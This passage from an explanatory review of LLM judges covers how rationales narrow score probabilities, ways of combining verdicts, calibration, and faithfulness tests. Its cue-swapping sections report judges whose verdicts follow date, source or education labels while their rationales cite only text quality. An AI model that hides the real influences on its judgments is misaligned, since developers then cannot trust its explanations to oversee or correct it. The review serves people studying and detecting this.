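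When Wang and colleagues used the mean, leaving out the rationale improved results in 30 of the 40 cases in which the judge scored texts one at a time. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 72.7% to 79.3%. Including a rationale reduced the average spread of GPT-4o's probabilities on RewardBench from 0.103 to 0.039, as the mechanism predicts.

So for pointwise scores, a developer who can read the probabilities may do better by not asking for reasons. But the results don't prove that narrowing caused the whole loss in accuracy. A rationale can also lead the judge to a worse score, as it did with the question about the tuning fork, and that would lower accuracy even if the probabilities stayed just as spread out.

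### Why small judges needed a rationale to compare texts

Some of the smaller judges did much worse without a rationale when they compared two texts in one prompt. On MT-Bench, Prometheus-2-7B fell from 75.4% to 33.4%.

A pairwise judge has to assess both answers, keep the assessments separate and compare them before its first output token. If a small model can't do all of that in the computation for a single token, a rationale lets it write down the strengths of each answer and refer back to them. Preserving the probabilities doesn't help if the judge hasn't worked out which answer is better. A pointwise judge has an easier task because it scores one answer at a time, and the developer's program compares the answers by subtracting one score from the other.

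Prometheus was also at a disadvantage because its developers had trained it to write feedback before its verdict, so it had rarely seen the format without feedback. This may have contributed to the fall, but neither explanation fully accounts for a score of 33.4%. A judge that had only lost useful information would score about 50% by guessing, so a score this far below suggests some systematic error, such as a strong preference for one position or a problem with the output format. Wang and colleagues don't explain the result in their main text, and it would be unwise to treat the 42-point drop as a measure of how much a rationale normally helps.

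### Does averaging explain Chiang and Lee's results?

Chiang and Lee found that judges scored more like people when they gave reasons, while Wang and colleagues found that reasons usually made scores worse. The way each group computed its scores could explain much of this disagreement. Chiang and Lee averaged 20 outputs per rating, which captured the variation between rationales. Wang and colleagues generated one greedy rationale and read the probabilities after it, when little variation was left.

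They say they didn't test averaging over many rationales, so this explanation is an inference. The results of *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* fit it well. With a complete prompt, GPT-4o's single scores after reasoning agreed with people less than its averaged scores without reasoning did, and averaging the reasoned scores closed the gap. The differences are small and come from one judge, but they are what you would expect if a single rationale hides the spread of scores and several rationales recover it.

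However, averaging can't explain everything. Chiang and Lee also averaged 20 outputs from their score-only prompt, and the rationale prompts still did much better. At most, averaging removed a handicap from the judges that reasoned, so their gain must have come from something else, such as the wording of the prompt or the content of the analysis.

Stureborg and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with this explanation, because a single direct score beat their average of ten reasoned scores. If the explanation were right, the average should have at least matched the direct score, even on a finer rating scale.

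Score-then-explain can test this idea because the judge gives its score before any rationale has narrowed the probabilities. If narrowing is the main problem, the mean score from one run per text should be more accurate in this order than when the rationale comes first. The gap should shrink with many runs, and Chiang and Lee found no significant difference between the two orders when they averaged 20 runs.

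### Combining the verdicts of thinking judges

Thinking mode seems to narrow models' verdicts in the same way. Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that the probabilities for a judge's verdict were "sharply peaked" once it had produced its reasoning. They therefore ran each judge several times, with the two texts in the opposite order for half the runs, and used the resulting verdicts instead of the probabilities.

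The simplest way to combine verdicts is a majority vote, but this discards the spread again. Suppose 12 runs on one pair produce five votes for A, four for B and three ties, while 12 runs on another produce nine for A, none for B and three ties. A majority vote gives A the win in both cases.

Dadkhahi and colleagues instead calculate how strongly the votes favour one side:

margin = ½ · ln((votes for A + 1) / (votes for B + 1))

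This gives 0.09 for the first pair and 1.15 for the second. A similar formula measures how common ties are. A small statistical model, fitted on a sample of labelled pairs, turns the two numbers into probabilities for "A", "tie" and "B". It then picks the verdict with the lowest expected error. Choosing B when A is better counts as twice as large an error as calling a tie, so a narrow majority can become a tie.

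These are Gemini-2.5-Flash's accuracies as a judge on three parts of RewardBench 2. Ties are among the correct answers, so the figures aren't comparable with ordinary accuracy on pairs.

| Task | Majority of 4 | Majority of 12 | Fitted model, 4 votes | Fitted model, 12 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 45.0% | 42.4% | 53.6% | 56.6% |
| Maths | 65.8% | 63.5% | 70.9% | 72.3% |
| Safety | 65.0% | 63.0% | 69.1% | 72.3% |

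Extra runs improved the fitted model on every RewardBench 2 task, though in most tasks the improvement levelled off at about 12 runs. Majority voting did not improve with extra runs, and sometimes got worse. On Chinese-to-English translations, the judge with two runs agreed with the consensus of the other raters more often than four of the eight human raters did. With 12 runs, it agreed more often than seven of them.

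Part of this gain came from the fitted model learning from labelled examples how often to call a tie, not from recovering the spread. In the factuality task, 53% of pairs were ties, but majority voting, which doesn't use labelled examples, called only about 6% of them ties. A developer without labelled pairs shouldn't expect the same improvement from averaging alone. The study also didn't include a judge that answered without thinking, so it shows how best to combine reasoned verdicts, not whether a judge should reason.

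The votes also depend on the prompt, not only on the judge's doubt about the texts. On one set of translations that people had rated as equal, ties made up between 12.4% and 37.6% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's verdicts, depending on which of three similar prompts it received.

### Is a confident judge more likely to be right?

A judge is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among verdicts with 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. If only 75% are, the judge is overconfident by 15 points. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which groups verdicts by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size.

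Narrowing makes it unsafe to use the score token's probability as a measure of confidence after reasoning. A 2 with a probability of 0.99 may only mean that the rationale argued for a 2. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, tested three alternatives on judges that reason first. They asked the judge to state its confidence, measured how often ten runs agreed, or trained a probe, a simple linear model that estimates the chance of a correct verdict from the judge's internal activations at its last token. These are the calibration errors for two of the judges, where lower is better:

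| Judge and benchmark | Stated confidence | Agreement of ten runs | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

On the hard questions in JudgeBench, agreement between runs was the worst of the three confidence measures. Its estimates were too high for Llama and too low for Qwen. Ten rationales can all contain the same mistake, and then their agreement is weak evidence that the verdict is right. On RewardBench, where the judges were usually correct, high stated confidence was mostly justified, and the probe did worse because it gave lower confidence estimates. The probe needs only one run, but it requires labelled training data and access to the model's activations, which commercial services normally don't provide.

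Agreement between runs can still help a developer decide which verdicts a person should check. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5-72B mark school science answers ten times each, and accepted a mark only if enough runs agreed. When the marks were just correct or incorrect, a stricter threshold raised accuracy from 77.4% to 81.1% and reduced the share of answers marked automatically from 98.2% to 85.6%. These figures imply that the model had correctly marked only about 52% of the extra answers passed to a person, which is close to guessing. With five possible marks, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.1%, but the share marked automatically fell from 92.8% to 54%. Agreement separated good marks from bad ones much less well on this finer scale, since the model had correctly marked about 53% of the extra answers passed on, not far below its accuracy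 on the ones it kept.

None of these results shows whether reasoning itself makes judges overconfident, because each compares judges that work in the same way. On tasks other than judging, *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports some evidence that more reasoning can raise small models' confidence faster than their accuracy. Those tasks were designed to contain reasoning traps, and the paper presents the effect as an observation, not a general law.

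Reasoning doesn't always make a model worse at representing disagreement. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) tested how well models predict the way human annotators split on a label. The kind of reasoning that models learn from problems with checkable answers made the predictions worse, but ordinary chain-of-thought prompting improved them for models trained on human feedback. A model that lists the different ways people might read a text may better estimate how they divide, but most judge prompts ask for an argument that ends in one verdict.

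### When the probabilities aren't available

A developer needs the probabilities of all the plausible scores to calculate a mean from one run, and not every interface returns them. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) notes that one commercial interface returns only the 20 most likely tokens. That should be enough for a scale of 1 to 5, but it can leave out some plausible scores on a scale of 1 to 100.

Averaging may add little even when the probabilities are complete. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) took yes-or-no verdicts from models and read the probabilities of both words. With Gemma, an open model from Google, the losing word was missing from the 100 most likely tokens in 84% to 99% of cases. In a sample where the researchers recovered its exact probability, the median was 10⁻¹⁰. For such a judge, the mean is practically the same as the most likely verdict. The paper ranks verdicts by log-odds,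 the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, because this distinguishes verdicts whose probabilities would otherwise all round to 1. But log-odds can only rank verdicts, and a larger value doesn't show that the judge had good reasons to be so sure.

If the interface returns no probabilities, the developer has to estimate the mean by sampling, as Liu and colleagues did for GPT-4 in G-Eval. Sampling takes many more tokens when the judge reasons. Twenty direct scores of 10 tokens each take 200 output tokens, while 20 scores with rationales of 150 tokens take more than 3,000, and thinking mode can take many times that. Direct scores are the obvious place to start for a pointwise score on a quality that the judge can assess without working anything out. A few reasoned verdicts may be more useful than any number of direct ones when a small judge compares pairs or when the judge has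 to solve a problem.

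## Do judges mention the cues that sway their verdicts?

Developers also ask for rationales to find out why a judge preferred one text to another. In Zheng and colleagues' example about business etiquette, GPT-4 changed its choice when the two answers swapped places, and neither rationale mentioned the order. Researchers have since run similar tests on hundreds of pairs, usually with labels unrelated to quality.

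### The cue-swapping test

A researcher attaches a label to each of two texts, such as "written in 2025" and "written in 1950". The judge picks the better text and gives its reasons. The researcher then swaps the labels without moving the texts and asks again. If the judge normally gives the same answer to the same prompt, a changed verdict must be due to the labels. The researcher can then check whether the rationale mentions the labels.

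The verdict shift rate is the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped. The cue acknowledgment rate is the share of rationales that mention the label. Here is an invented set of ten pairs:

| Pairs | Choice when the first text has the 2025 label | Choice when the second text has it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | First | First |
| 2 | Second | Second |
| 3 | First | Second |
| 1 | Second | First |

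The verdict changed for four of the ten pairs, so the verdict shift rate is 40%. If two of the 20 rationales mention the date, the cue acknowledgment rate is 10%.

The two main studies of judges define the shift rate this way but calculate the change in how often the judge picks the first text. In the example, the judge picks the first text seven times with one labelling and five times with the other, a difference of 20 points. This is lower than the share of verdicts that changed because the judge followed the 2025 label in three pairs and the 1950 label in one, and these partly cancel out. The published shifts therefore measure a net preference for one label, and the share of verdicts that changed may be higher.

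A nonzero acknowledgment rate, such as 10%, is also hard to interpret because it includes rationales for verdicts that the labels didn't change. If both mentions of the date came from rationales for unchanged verdicts, no rationale for a changed verdict mentioned it.

The method comes from research on how models answer ordinary questions. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. These features changed the models' answers but didn't appear in their step-by-step explanations. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave hints to two models trained to reason at length. Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that when the hints influenced their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them 25% of the time and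 DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

### Two judges that never mentioned the labels

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, applied the test to GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a set of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. Some labels dated the text to 1950 or 2025. Others attributed it to a human, a language model, an unknown source or, on ELI5 only, a human expert. People had written all the texts, so the language-model label was always false.

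Both judges favoured the texts with the 2025 label:

| Judge and dataset | First text chosen when labelled 2025 | First text chosen when labelled 1950 | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ELI5 | 72% | 42% | 30 points |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, ELI5 | 58% | 42% | 16 points |
| GPT-4o, LitBench | 77% | 61% | 16 points |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, LitBench | 77% | 73% | 4 points |

The paper reports no confidence intervals. With 100 pairs, a 4-point shift is too small to establish a preference. Even if only four verdicts changed, all towards the newer label, four random changes would all go the same way one time in eight. A 16-point shift is statistically significant at the 5% level unless more than about 66 of the 100 verdicts changed and most of the changes cancelled out.

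Source labels usually had smaller effects. On ELI5, the judges preferred "human" to "language model", "human" to "unknown", and "language model" to "unknown" by 3 to 7 points each. GPT-4o preferred "expert" to "unknown" by 18 points. On LitBench, Gemini responded little to dates but preferred "human" to "language model" by 22 points, compared with 16 for GPT-4o.

None of the roughly 3,400 rationales mentioned a label. The judges instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness.

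The prompt made the judges less likely to mention the labels. It asked for the verdict first and then for "a brief explanation of why this response is better", which a judge can give by discussing the text's merits without reporting what influenced its choice. The result is good evidence that rationales of this common kind don't reveal such influences, but it doesn't show what a judge would write if asked about the labels directly.

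### Six judges and six kinds of cue

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Three judges were closed models (GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Claude-3-Haiku), and three were open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download (Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-235B and Llama3-70B). All six are old by now. GPT-4o's results for source and date are almost identical to those in the earlier paper, so they shouldn't count as an independent replication.

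These are the acknowledgment rates, in per cent, with ELI5 before the slash and LitBench after it:

| Judge | Source | Date | Education | Age | Gender | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 2.5 / 1.5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 3.5 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 1.5 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.5 / 1.5 | 46 / 0 | 58 / 6.5 | 8 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 25 / 1 |
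| Qwen3-235B | 2 / 0 | 57 / 5 | 76 / 13 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 46 / 4 |
| Llama3-70B | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 7 / 5.5 | 7.5 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

And these are the shifts on LitBench for the three cues with the largest effects. They show how strongly each judge preferred the label "human" to "language model", "2025" to "1950", and "educated" to "uneducated":

| Judge | Source | Date | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
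| GPT-4o | 16 points | 16 points | 8 points |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 7 points | 9 points | 19 points |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 25 points | 71 points | 65 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45 points | 31 points | 35 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 25 points | 29 points | 74 points |
| Llama3-70B | 11 points | 14 points | 46 points |

Claude-3-Haiku's result for dates is the clearest example of an unreported influence. A net shift of 71 points means that swapping the dates changed the verdict for at least 71 of the 100 pairs of stories, yet no rationale mentioned a date. Qwen3-235B's result for education is nearly as clear, since at least 74 verdicts changed but only 13% of the 200 rationales mentioned education. Even if every mention came from a pair whose verdict changed, more than 80% of the rationales for those pairs did not mention education.

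Most of the judges also favoured texts labelled as the work of an older author, by up to 29 points on LitBench, where no rationale mentioned age.

Gender and ethnicity had small effects with no consistent direction. The results suggest that the judges had no strong overall preference for one gender, but the net figures can't quite support the conclusion by Marioriyad and colleagues that the judges are effectively insensitive to gender labels on these tasks. If a judge switched to the text labeled "female" in 15 pairs and to the one labeled "male" in another 15, the net shift would be zero, although 30 verdicts had changed.

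The ethnicity results also show that a judge can mention a cue without being influenced much by it. On ELI5, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its rationales, but its net preference was only 3 points. Marioriyad and colleagues describe a perfectly faithful judge as one with few verdict shifts and, where relevant, a moderate or high acknowledgment rate. But a judge needn't mention a label that it ignores, so requiring acknowledgment only makes sense for verdicts that the label changed.

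The paper also contrasts closed judges, which almost never mention cues, with open-weight judges, which sometimes do. The closed judges' rates never exceeded 3.5%, but the contrast depends on Gemma and Qwen, mostly on their ELI5 results. Both mentioned cues much less often on LitBench, and the rates for Llama, which is also open-weight, never exceeded 7.5%. Two models aren't enough to show that openness makes the difference, and releasing a model's parameters wouldn't obviously change how it writes a rationale.

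The datasets may differ because of what the judge is assessing. A scientific explanation from 1950 could be out of date, so a judge can give the date as a reason for its choice. It's harder to justify preferring a story because it's recent. If this explanation is right, the judges mentioned a cue more readily when it sounded like a legitimate reason, and a developer reading the rationales would be least likely to notice the biases that are hardest to defend.

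### Labels on equally good summaries

In both studies, one text in a pair could be better than the other. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, mostly used pairs with no real difference in quality. One language model wrote two paraphrases of a summary, and the judge chose between them or called a tie. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92. The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

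The researchers kept the summaries fixed and changed only the labels. This is a causal design because any systematic change from the unlabelled condition should be due to the labels. There were five conditions:

- Blind: no labels.
- Truth: one summary labelled as a language model's work and the other as the output of a traditional extractive system, which picks sentences from the source.
- Flip: the same labels the other way round.
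- Placebo: official-looking labels with no useful information.
- Reveal-After: flipped labels first, then the true ones, with a chance to revise the verdict.

For paraphrases by a single model, the "true" labels are only a convention, since neither summary came from a traditional system.

Tapwal and colleagues measured the movement towards the label-favoured summary by taking the share of choices it received with labels and subtracting the share it received in the blind condition. They also calculated what fraction of all the movement went in that direction. This fraction can mislead because it equals 1 whenever all the movement is towards the label-favoured summary, whether the judge moves by 50 points or by one.

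With the simplest prompt, which asked for a verdict and a short explanation, the judges never called a tie. This is how often they chose summary 1, which had the language-model label in the truth condition:

| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% |
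| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

Adding labels changed the verdicts, since the choices were close to even without them. But it isn't clear that the judges responded to what the labels meant, because the placebo labels often changed the verdicts just as much. If the flip condition really exchanged the labels, a judge that preferred the language-model label should have switched to summary 2. Mistral, Qwen and Zephyr chose summary 1 exactly as often as before, so their shift on the swap test would be zero. The paper describes these results inconsistently, calling label-following negligible in the main text and strong in the appendix.

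To see whether labels also influenced the explanations, Tapwal and colleagues looked at cases where the verdict was the same with and without flipped labels. They turned each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured its distance from the blind version as (1 − cosine similarity)/2, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for opposite ones. The average distance was about 0.75 to 0.81, which they interpret as substantial rewriting.

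A value of 0.75 seems too large, because under this formula it means a cosine similarity of −0.5, which would be very odd for two explanations of the same choice between the same summaries. The paper also defines a second measure, the share of explanations that changed by more than a set threshold, and the published figures might be that measure instead.

They also scored each explanation 1 if its embedding was closer to a description of the favoured label, 0 if it was closer to the other label, and 0.5 for a tie. Mistral averaged about 0.43 and Llama 0.25 to 0.35, while the other three models were at or below 0.10. Every average is below 0.5, so all five models' explanations were closer to the other label more often than to the favoured one, though Tapwal and colleagues treat Mistral and Llama as the most label-aligned. The study gives much better evidence that labels changed verdicts than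 that they shaped the explanations. It didn't count how often the explanations named a label.

### Does silence mean that the reasons are invented?

Suppose a judge compares two stories. When the first story has the 2025 label, the judge praises its lively dialogue. When the second has the label, the judge praises its imagery. Both comments could be true, and both qualities could have contributed to the verdicts, with the label deciding a close comparison. The rationales are incomplete because they omit the label, but the reasons they give may still be real.

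Suppose the judge calls the first story better paced, then calls the second better paced after the swap. The stories haven't changed, so at least one rationale is wrong. Comparing the two rationales for each changed verdict could therefore reveal more than searching them for mentions of the label. Neither of the two cue-swapping papers reports such a comparison, so their results show that the rationales left out an influence, but not how much of the rest was false.

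Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, make a similar objection to the hint experiments. They argue that a written explanation has to compress a complicated computation, so it will leave out some influences even when it accurately reports others. An explanation that omits the hint may therefore be incomplete rather than unfaithful.

Zaman and Srivastava gave models multiple-choice questions with hints from a supposed Stanford professor, from an answer key in the metadata, or from black squares marking an option. In three small models, about 80% or more of the answers that switched to the hinted option came with reasoning that didn't mention the hint. They then looked for signs that this reasoning had still contributed to the answer.

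One test replaced the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the model had been using the reasoning. In many settings, the answer changed for more than 20% of the explanations that didn't mention the cue. The highest rate was about 60%, but in some settings the answer never changed. Another test, which made a model unlearn individual reasoning steps, gave higher rates for the two Llama models and mostly low ones for Gemma.

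They then gave each model the original question without the hint, together with reasoning it had written when the hint was present. With the professor hint, this reasoning raised the probability of the hinted answer for all three small models on all three datasets, so the hint had influenced the answers partly by changing the reasoning. With the metadata hint, most of the effect usually bypassed the written reasoning.

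Their third argument is about sampling. If a model leaves out a hint only because it has limited space, it should mention the hint in some of its other attempts. From *n* sampled answers that follow the hint, of which *c* mention it, they estimate the chance that at least one of *k* attempts mentions it:

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With the professor hint, Gemma's rate rose to nearly 90% with 16 attempts, while the other two small models stayed below 50%. With the metadata and black-square hints, extra attempts made little difference for the small models.

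This is the weakest of the three arguments, because the chance that at least one answer mentions the hint rises with more attempts even if the model mentions it only occasionally. If two of 20 answers mention it, the chance is 10% with one attempt and 76% with ten. Zaman and Srivastava argue that random mentions would produce similar growth for every kind of hint. But different rates of mention could explain the pattern, because the curve stays nearly flat for a hint that the model almost never mentions. In the example above, a person who reads a single rationale still has only a 10% chance of learning about the hint.

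There is stronger evidence that reasoning can affect an answer even when it doesn't mention the cue, but it comes from multiple-choice questions and doesn't carry over to the cue-swapping studies of judges. In those studies, the judge wrote its verdict before its reasons, so the label can't have influenced the verdict through the written reasons. It might in a judge that explains before scoring. For example, a 2025 label could lead the judge to describe a story more generously and then, because of that description, score it higher.

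Even so, a rationale could mislead a reader about the quality of its reasoning. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, a hint led a model to treat an electrical path as a physical path that had to be kept clear. This reasoning may have led the model to its answer, but it was bad, and the model wouldn't have used it without the hint. A developer who read it would see the error but not that the hint had caused it.

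Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all reasoning is faithful, and their objection doesn't undermine the practical finding that a developer can't rule out a label's influence on a verdict just because the rationale doesn't mention it. The stronger claim that such a rationale is entirely made up needs other evidence.

### What can a developer do about cues?

If a judge has a thinking mode, its thinking may mention cues that its final rationale leaves out. Young gave hints to 12 open-weight reasoning models, and a keyword search found references to the hints in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the rates were 93% and 0%. These models were answering multiple-choice questions, but a developer who keeps only a judge's final rationale could lose similar information.

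A keyword search is a crude test because it can count hints that a model mentions only to reject, and it can miss some influences altogether. *Context Over Content* (2026) searches the thinking of a DeepSeek-R1 judge for signs that it considered the consequences of its verdicts, and calls its count a conservative lower bound because the search can miss cases. The measured rate also depends heavily on the method. Young's main classifier found that models acknowledged 69.7% of the hints that changed their answers, while a second method found 82.6%. For hints that cited a professor, the figures were 53.9% and 97.3%.

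The most direct remedy is to remove the labels. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models judged sets of story constraints that they or other models had selected from a shared pool. The sets contained no writing style that could identify their source. The judges didn't favour their own selections when the source was hidden. When the sets were labelled, they gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another model's, regardless of which model had actually selected them.

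Hiding the label may not be enough for ordinary texts, because a model's favourite words and rhythms can also identify it, as *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) points out. The study found a small but detectable bias from author labels in filenames, and it recommends scrambling the metadata and averaging over several models and runs. Texts without an informative label often scored lower than texts attributed to either a person or a model. Removing only some of the labels in a comparison could therefore introduce a new bias, so a developer should remove them all.

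A developer who can't remove every cue would do best to start with the most authoritative claims. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested how added notes affect judges that assess the work of AI agents. Asserting in a note that a particular problem was present moved the verdict much more than asking the judge to check for one. Notes attributed to an expert had the largest effect, and "definitely" had more effect than "might". Naming a source without asserting anything had about as much effect as irrelevant text of the same length.

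In Tapwal and colleagues' method, Proof-Before-Preference, the judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with supporting quotations. It then scores the summaries using only those notes, which it can no longer edit, and derives its verdict from the scores. With this method, the labels changed the judges' choices by about one percentage point at most. When the researchers revealed the true labels after the flipped ones, the judges revised 5% to 22% of their verdicts, compared with 76% to 85% under the simplest prompt.

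But the judges reached this stability mostly by calling ties, which they did in 82% to 94% of blind comparisons. A tie is the right verdict for two equally good summaries, but a judge that always called ties would look even more stable. The paper doesn't show whether judges using the method still pick the better summary when the two differ in quality.

Asking the judge to consider the criteria before deciding, without fixed notes, didn't solve the problem. With the true labels, Gemma-2-9B's ties fell from 840 to 215 in 1,000 comparisons, and the number of times it chose the summary labeled as a language model's rose from 97 to 680. Adding redundant text to a summary or making its tone more confident also swayed judges more easily with this prompt than with the simplest one.

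None of these studies asked the judge to disclose any label that affected its verdict. The answers would still need checking. Qwen3-235B often mentioned ethnicity when it had almost no net effect, and a judge asked about labels might attribute verdicts to labels that didn't change them. Swapping the labels and running the judge again is a better check because it works even if the judge's explanation isn't accurate.

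## Is the verdict formed by the written reasoning or before it?

When an explain-then-score judge gives the bridge summary a 2, it may have reached that score by writing the rationale, or it may have formed the score first and written the rationale only to justify it. The main cue-swapping studies can't show which happened, because their judges gave the verdict before the reasons.

A researcher can test the two hypotheses by changing the rationale before the judge gives its verdict:

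| Change to the rationale | If the rationale produces the verdict | If the verdict was already settled |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it short | The verdict often changes, because part of the argument is missing | The verdict stays the same |
| Insert a mistake | The verdict tends to follow the mistake | The verdict stays the same |
| Reword it | The verdict stays the same if the meaning does | The verdict stays the same |
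| Replace it with filler, such as dots | The judge gives whatever verdict it would have reached without reasoning | The verdict stays the same |

Rewording the rationale tests whether its exact wording carries information that a reader can't see. If it does, the verdict might change even though the meaning hasn't. Rewording doesn't show whether the verdict is formed by the written reasoning or before it. Replacing the rationale with filler also tests whether a model benefits from having more tokens to compute with, whatever they contain.

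Both hypotheses are extremes, since a judge could lean towards a score of 2 and then confirm or abandon it while writing. An unchanged verdict doesn't prove that the rationale had no effect. If the rationale gives two good reasons for a 2, the judge may still give a 2 after one of them is removed.

### The original tests

The four tests come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, so their results are about answering questions, not judging texts. For each question, they sampled 100 pieces of reasoning. They cut each one off after each sentence in turn, asked the model for an answer, and checked whether it matched its answer after the full reasoning.

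The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of mostly school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems.

A second model rewrote one sentence of the first model's reasoning to include a mistake, and the first model continued from there. In one AQuA problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the second model changed the 24% to 20%, the first model calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67%. If it had settled on 7.2% before writing its reasoning, the change shouldn't have affected its answer.

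Lanham and colleagues summarised each test with a number that is 0 if the change never affects the answer and rises as it affects more answers. These are the results for five of the eight sets:

| Questions | Effect of cutting | Effect of a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
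| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Accuracy with dots in place of the reasoning was never higher than accuracy with no reasoning, so extra computation alone didn't explain why reasoning helped. Rewording the reasoning left accuracy about the same, so the benefit didn't seem to depend on the exact wording.

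### Have researchers run these tests on judges?

A brief search found no study that cuts short, corrupts or rewords a judge's own rationale, though one may exist. *C2-Faith* (2026) makes a similar change to the text being judged, replacing one step of a correct maths solution with a plausible but illogical one. This tests whether a judge can find a fault in someone else's reasoning. It does not test whether the judge's verdict depends on its own reasoning.

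Tapwal and colleagues, who tested judges by changing labels, give a formal condition for a faithful explanation. With *X* for the texts, *e* for the explanation and *r* for the ranking, the condition is

Pr(r | X, e) = Pr(r | X)

The condition is that, once the texts are known, the explanation shouldn't change the probability of any ranking. This is an odd requirement for a judge that reasons first. Suppose such a judge argues for each of two summaries half the time, and always chooses the one it argued for. Before we read the rationale, the probability that it will choose the first summary is 0.5. Afterwards it is 0 or 1. The condition fails because the verdict follows from the rationale, which would count in the rationale's favour in the tests by Lanham and colleagues. Tapwal and colleagues measure the effect of labels rather than checking the condition directly.

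The Proof-Before-Preference method fixes the judge's notes before scoring, so the judge can't adjust them to fit the scores. It could still write slanted notes if it favoured one summary from the start.

A corruption test on a judge would be easy to run. A researcher could change the rationale for the bridge summary to state that the closure comes first and its effects follow, then check whether the score rises above 2. A higher score would show that the written rationale can affect the score even when it is false, but it wouldn't prove that the original rationale had produced the original 2.

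### Changing the judge's activations

Another way to look for an early decision is to examine the judge's internal computation. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces activations, the numbers that later layers work with. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) used two main methods to study these activations in open-weight judges.

The first is activation patching, which tests whether particular activations affect the verdict. For a pair of answers, it works like this:

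1. Run the judge on the pair, then run it again with the answers swapped.
2. Take the activations from one layer of the second run, at the position where the judge is about to give its verdict.
3. Put them into the same place in the first run, let the remaining layers finish, and see whether the verdict changes.

Mukherjee and Sitaram patched 41 judges at ten depths, using 8 to 12 pairs for each judge. They recorded the earliest depth at which the patch changed the verdict for more than half the pairs. The median depth was 58% of the way through the network, or roughly layer 23 of a 40-layer model.

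They also tried to read the verdict directly from each layer by applying the model's final output step to that layer's activations, but the result didn't match the final verdict until a median depth of 0.91. So the middle layers already contained enough to determine the verdict, but in a form that only later layers could turn into an answer. When judges scored one answer against a rubric, the decision formed later, at 0.9 to 1.0. The depths are approximate because there were only ten steps.

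Every token goes through all the layers, and the 0.58 is a point within the computation of one token, so it doesn't show that judges decide before they write their reasoning. Mukherjee and Sitaram read the verdict from a single pass through the model and never mention a rationale before it. Their main results therefore concern how a judge reaches a verdict without written reasoning. An appendix table lists "CoT pre-commit" at about 0.80, which might mean that judges had settled 80% of verdicts before writing their reasoning. But the paper doesn't explain how they measured this, so it is weak evidence.

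### Information that doesn't reach the verdict

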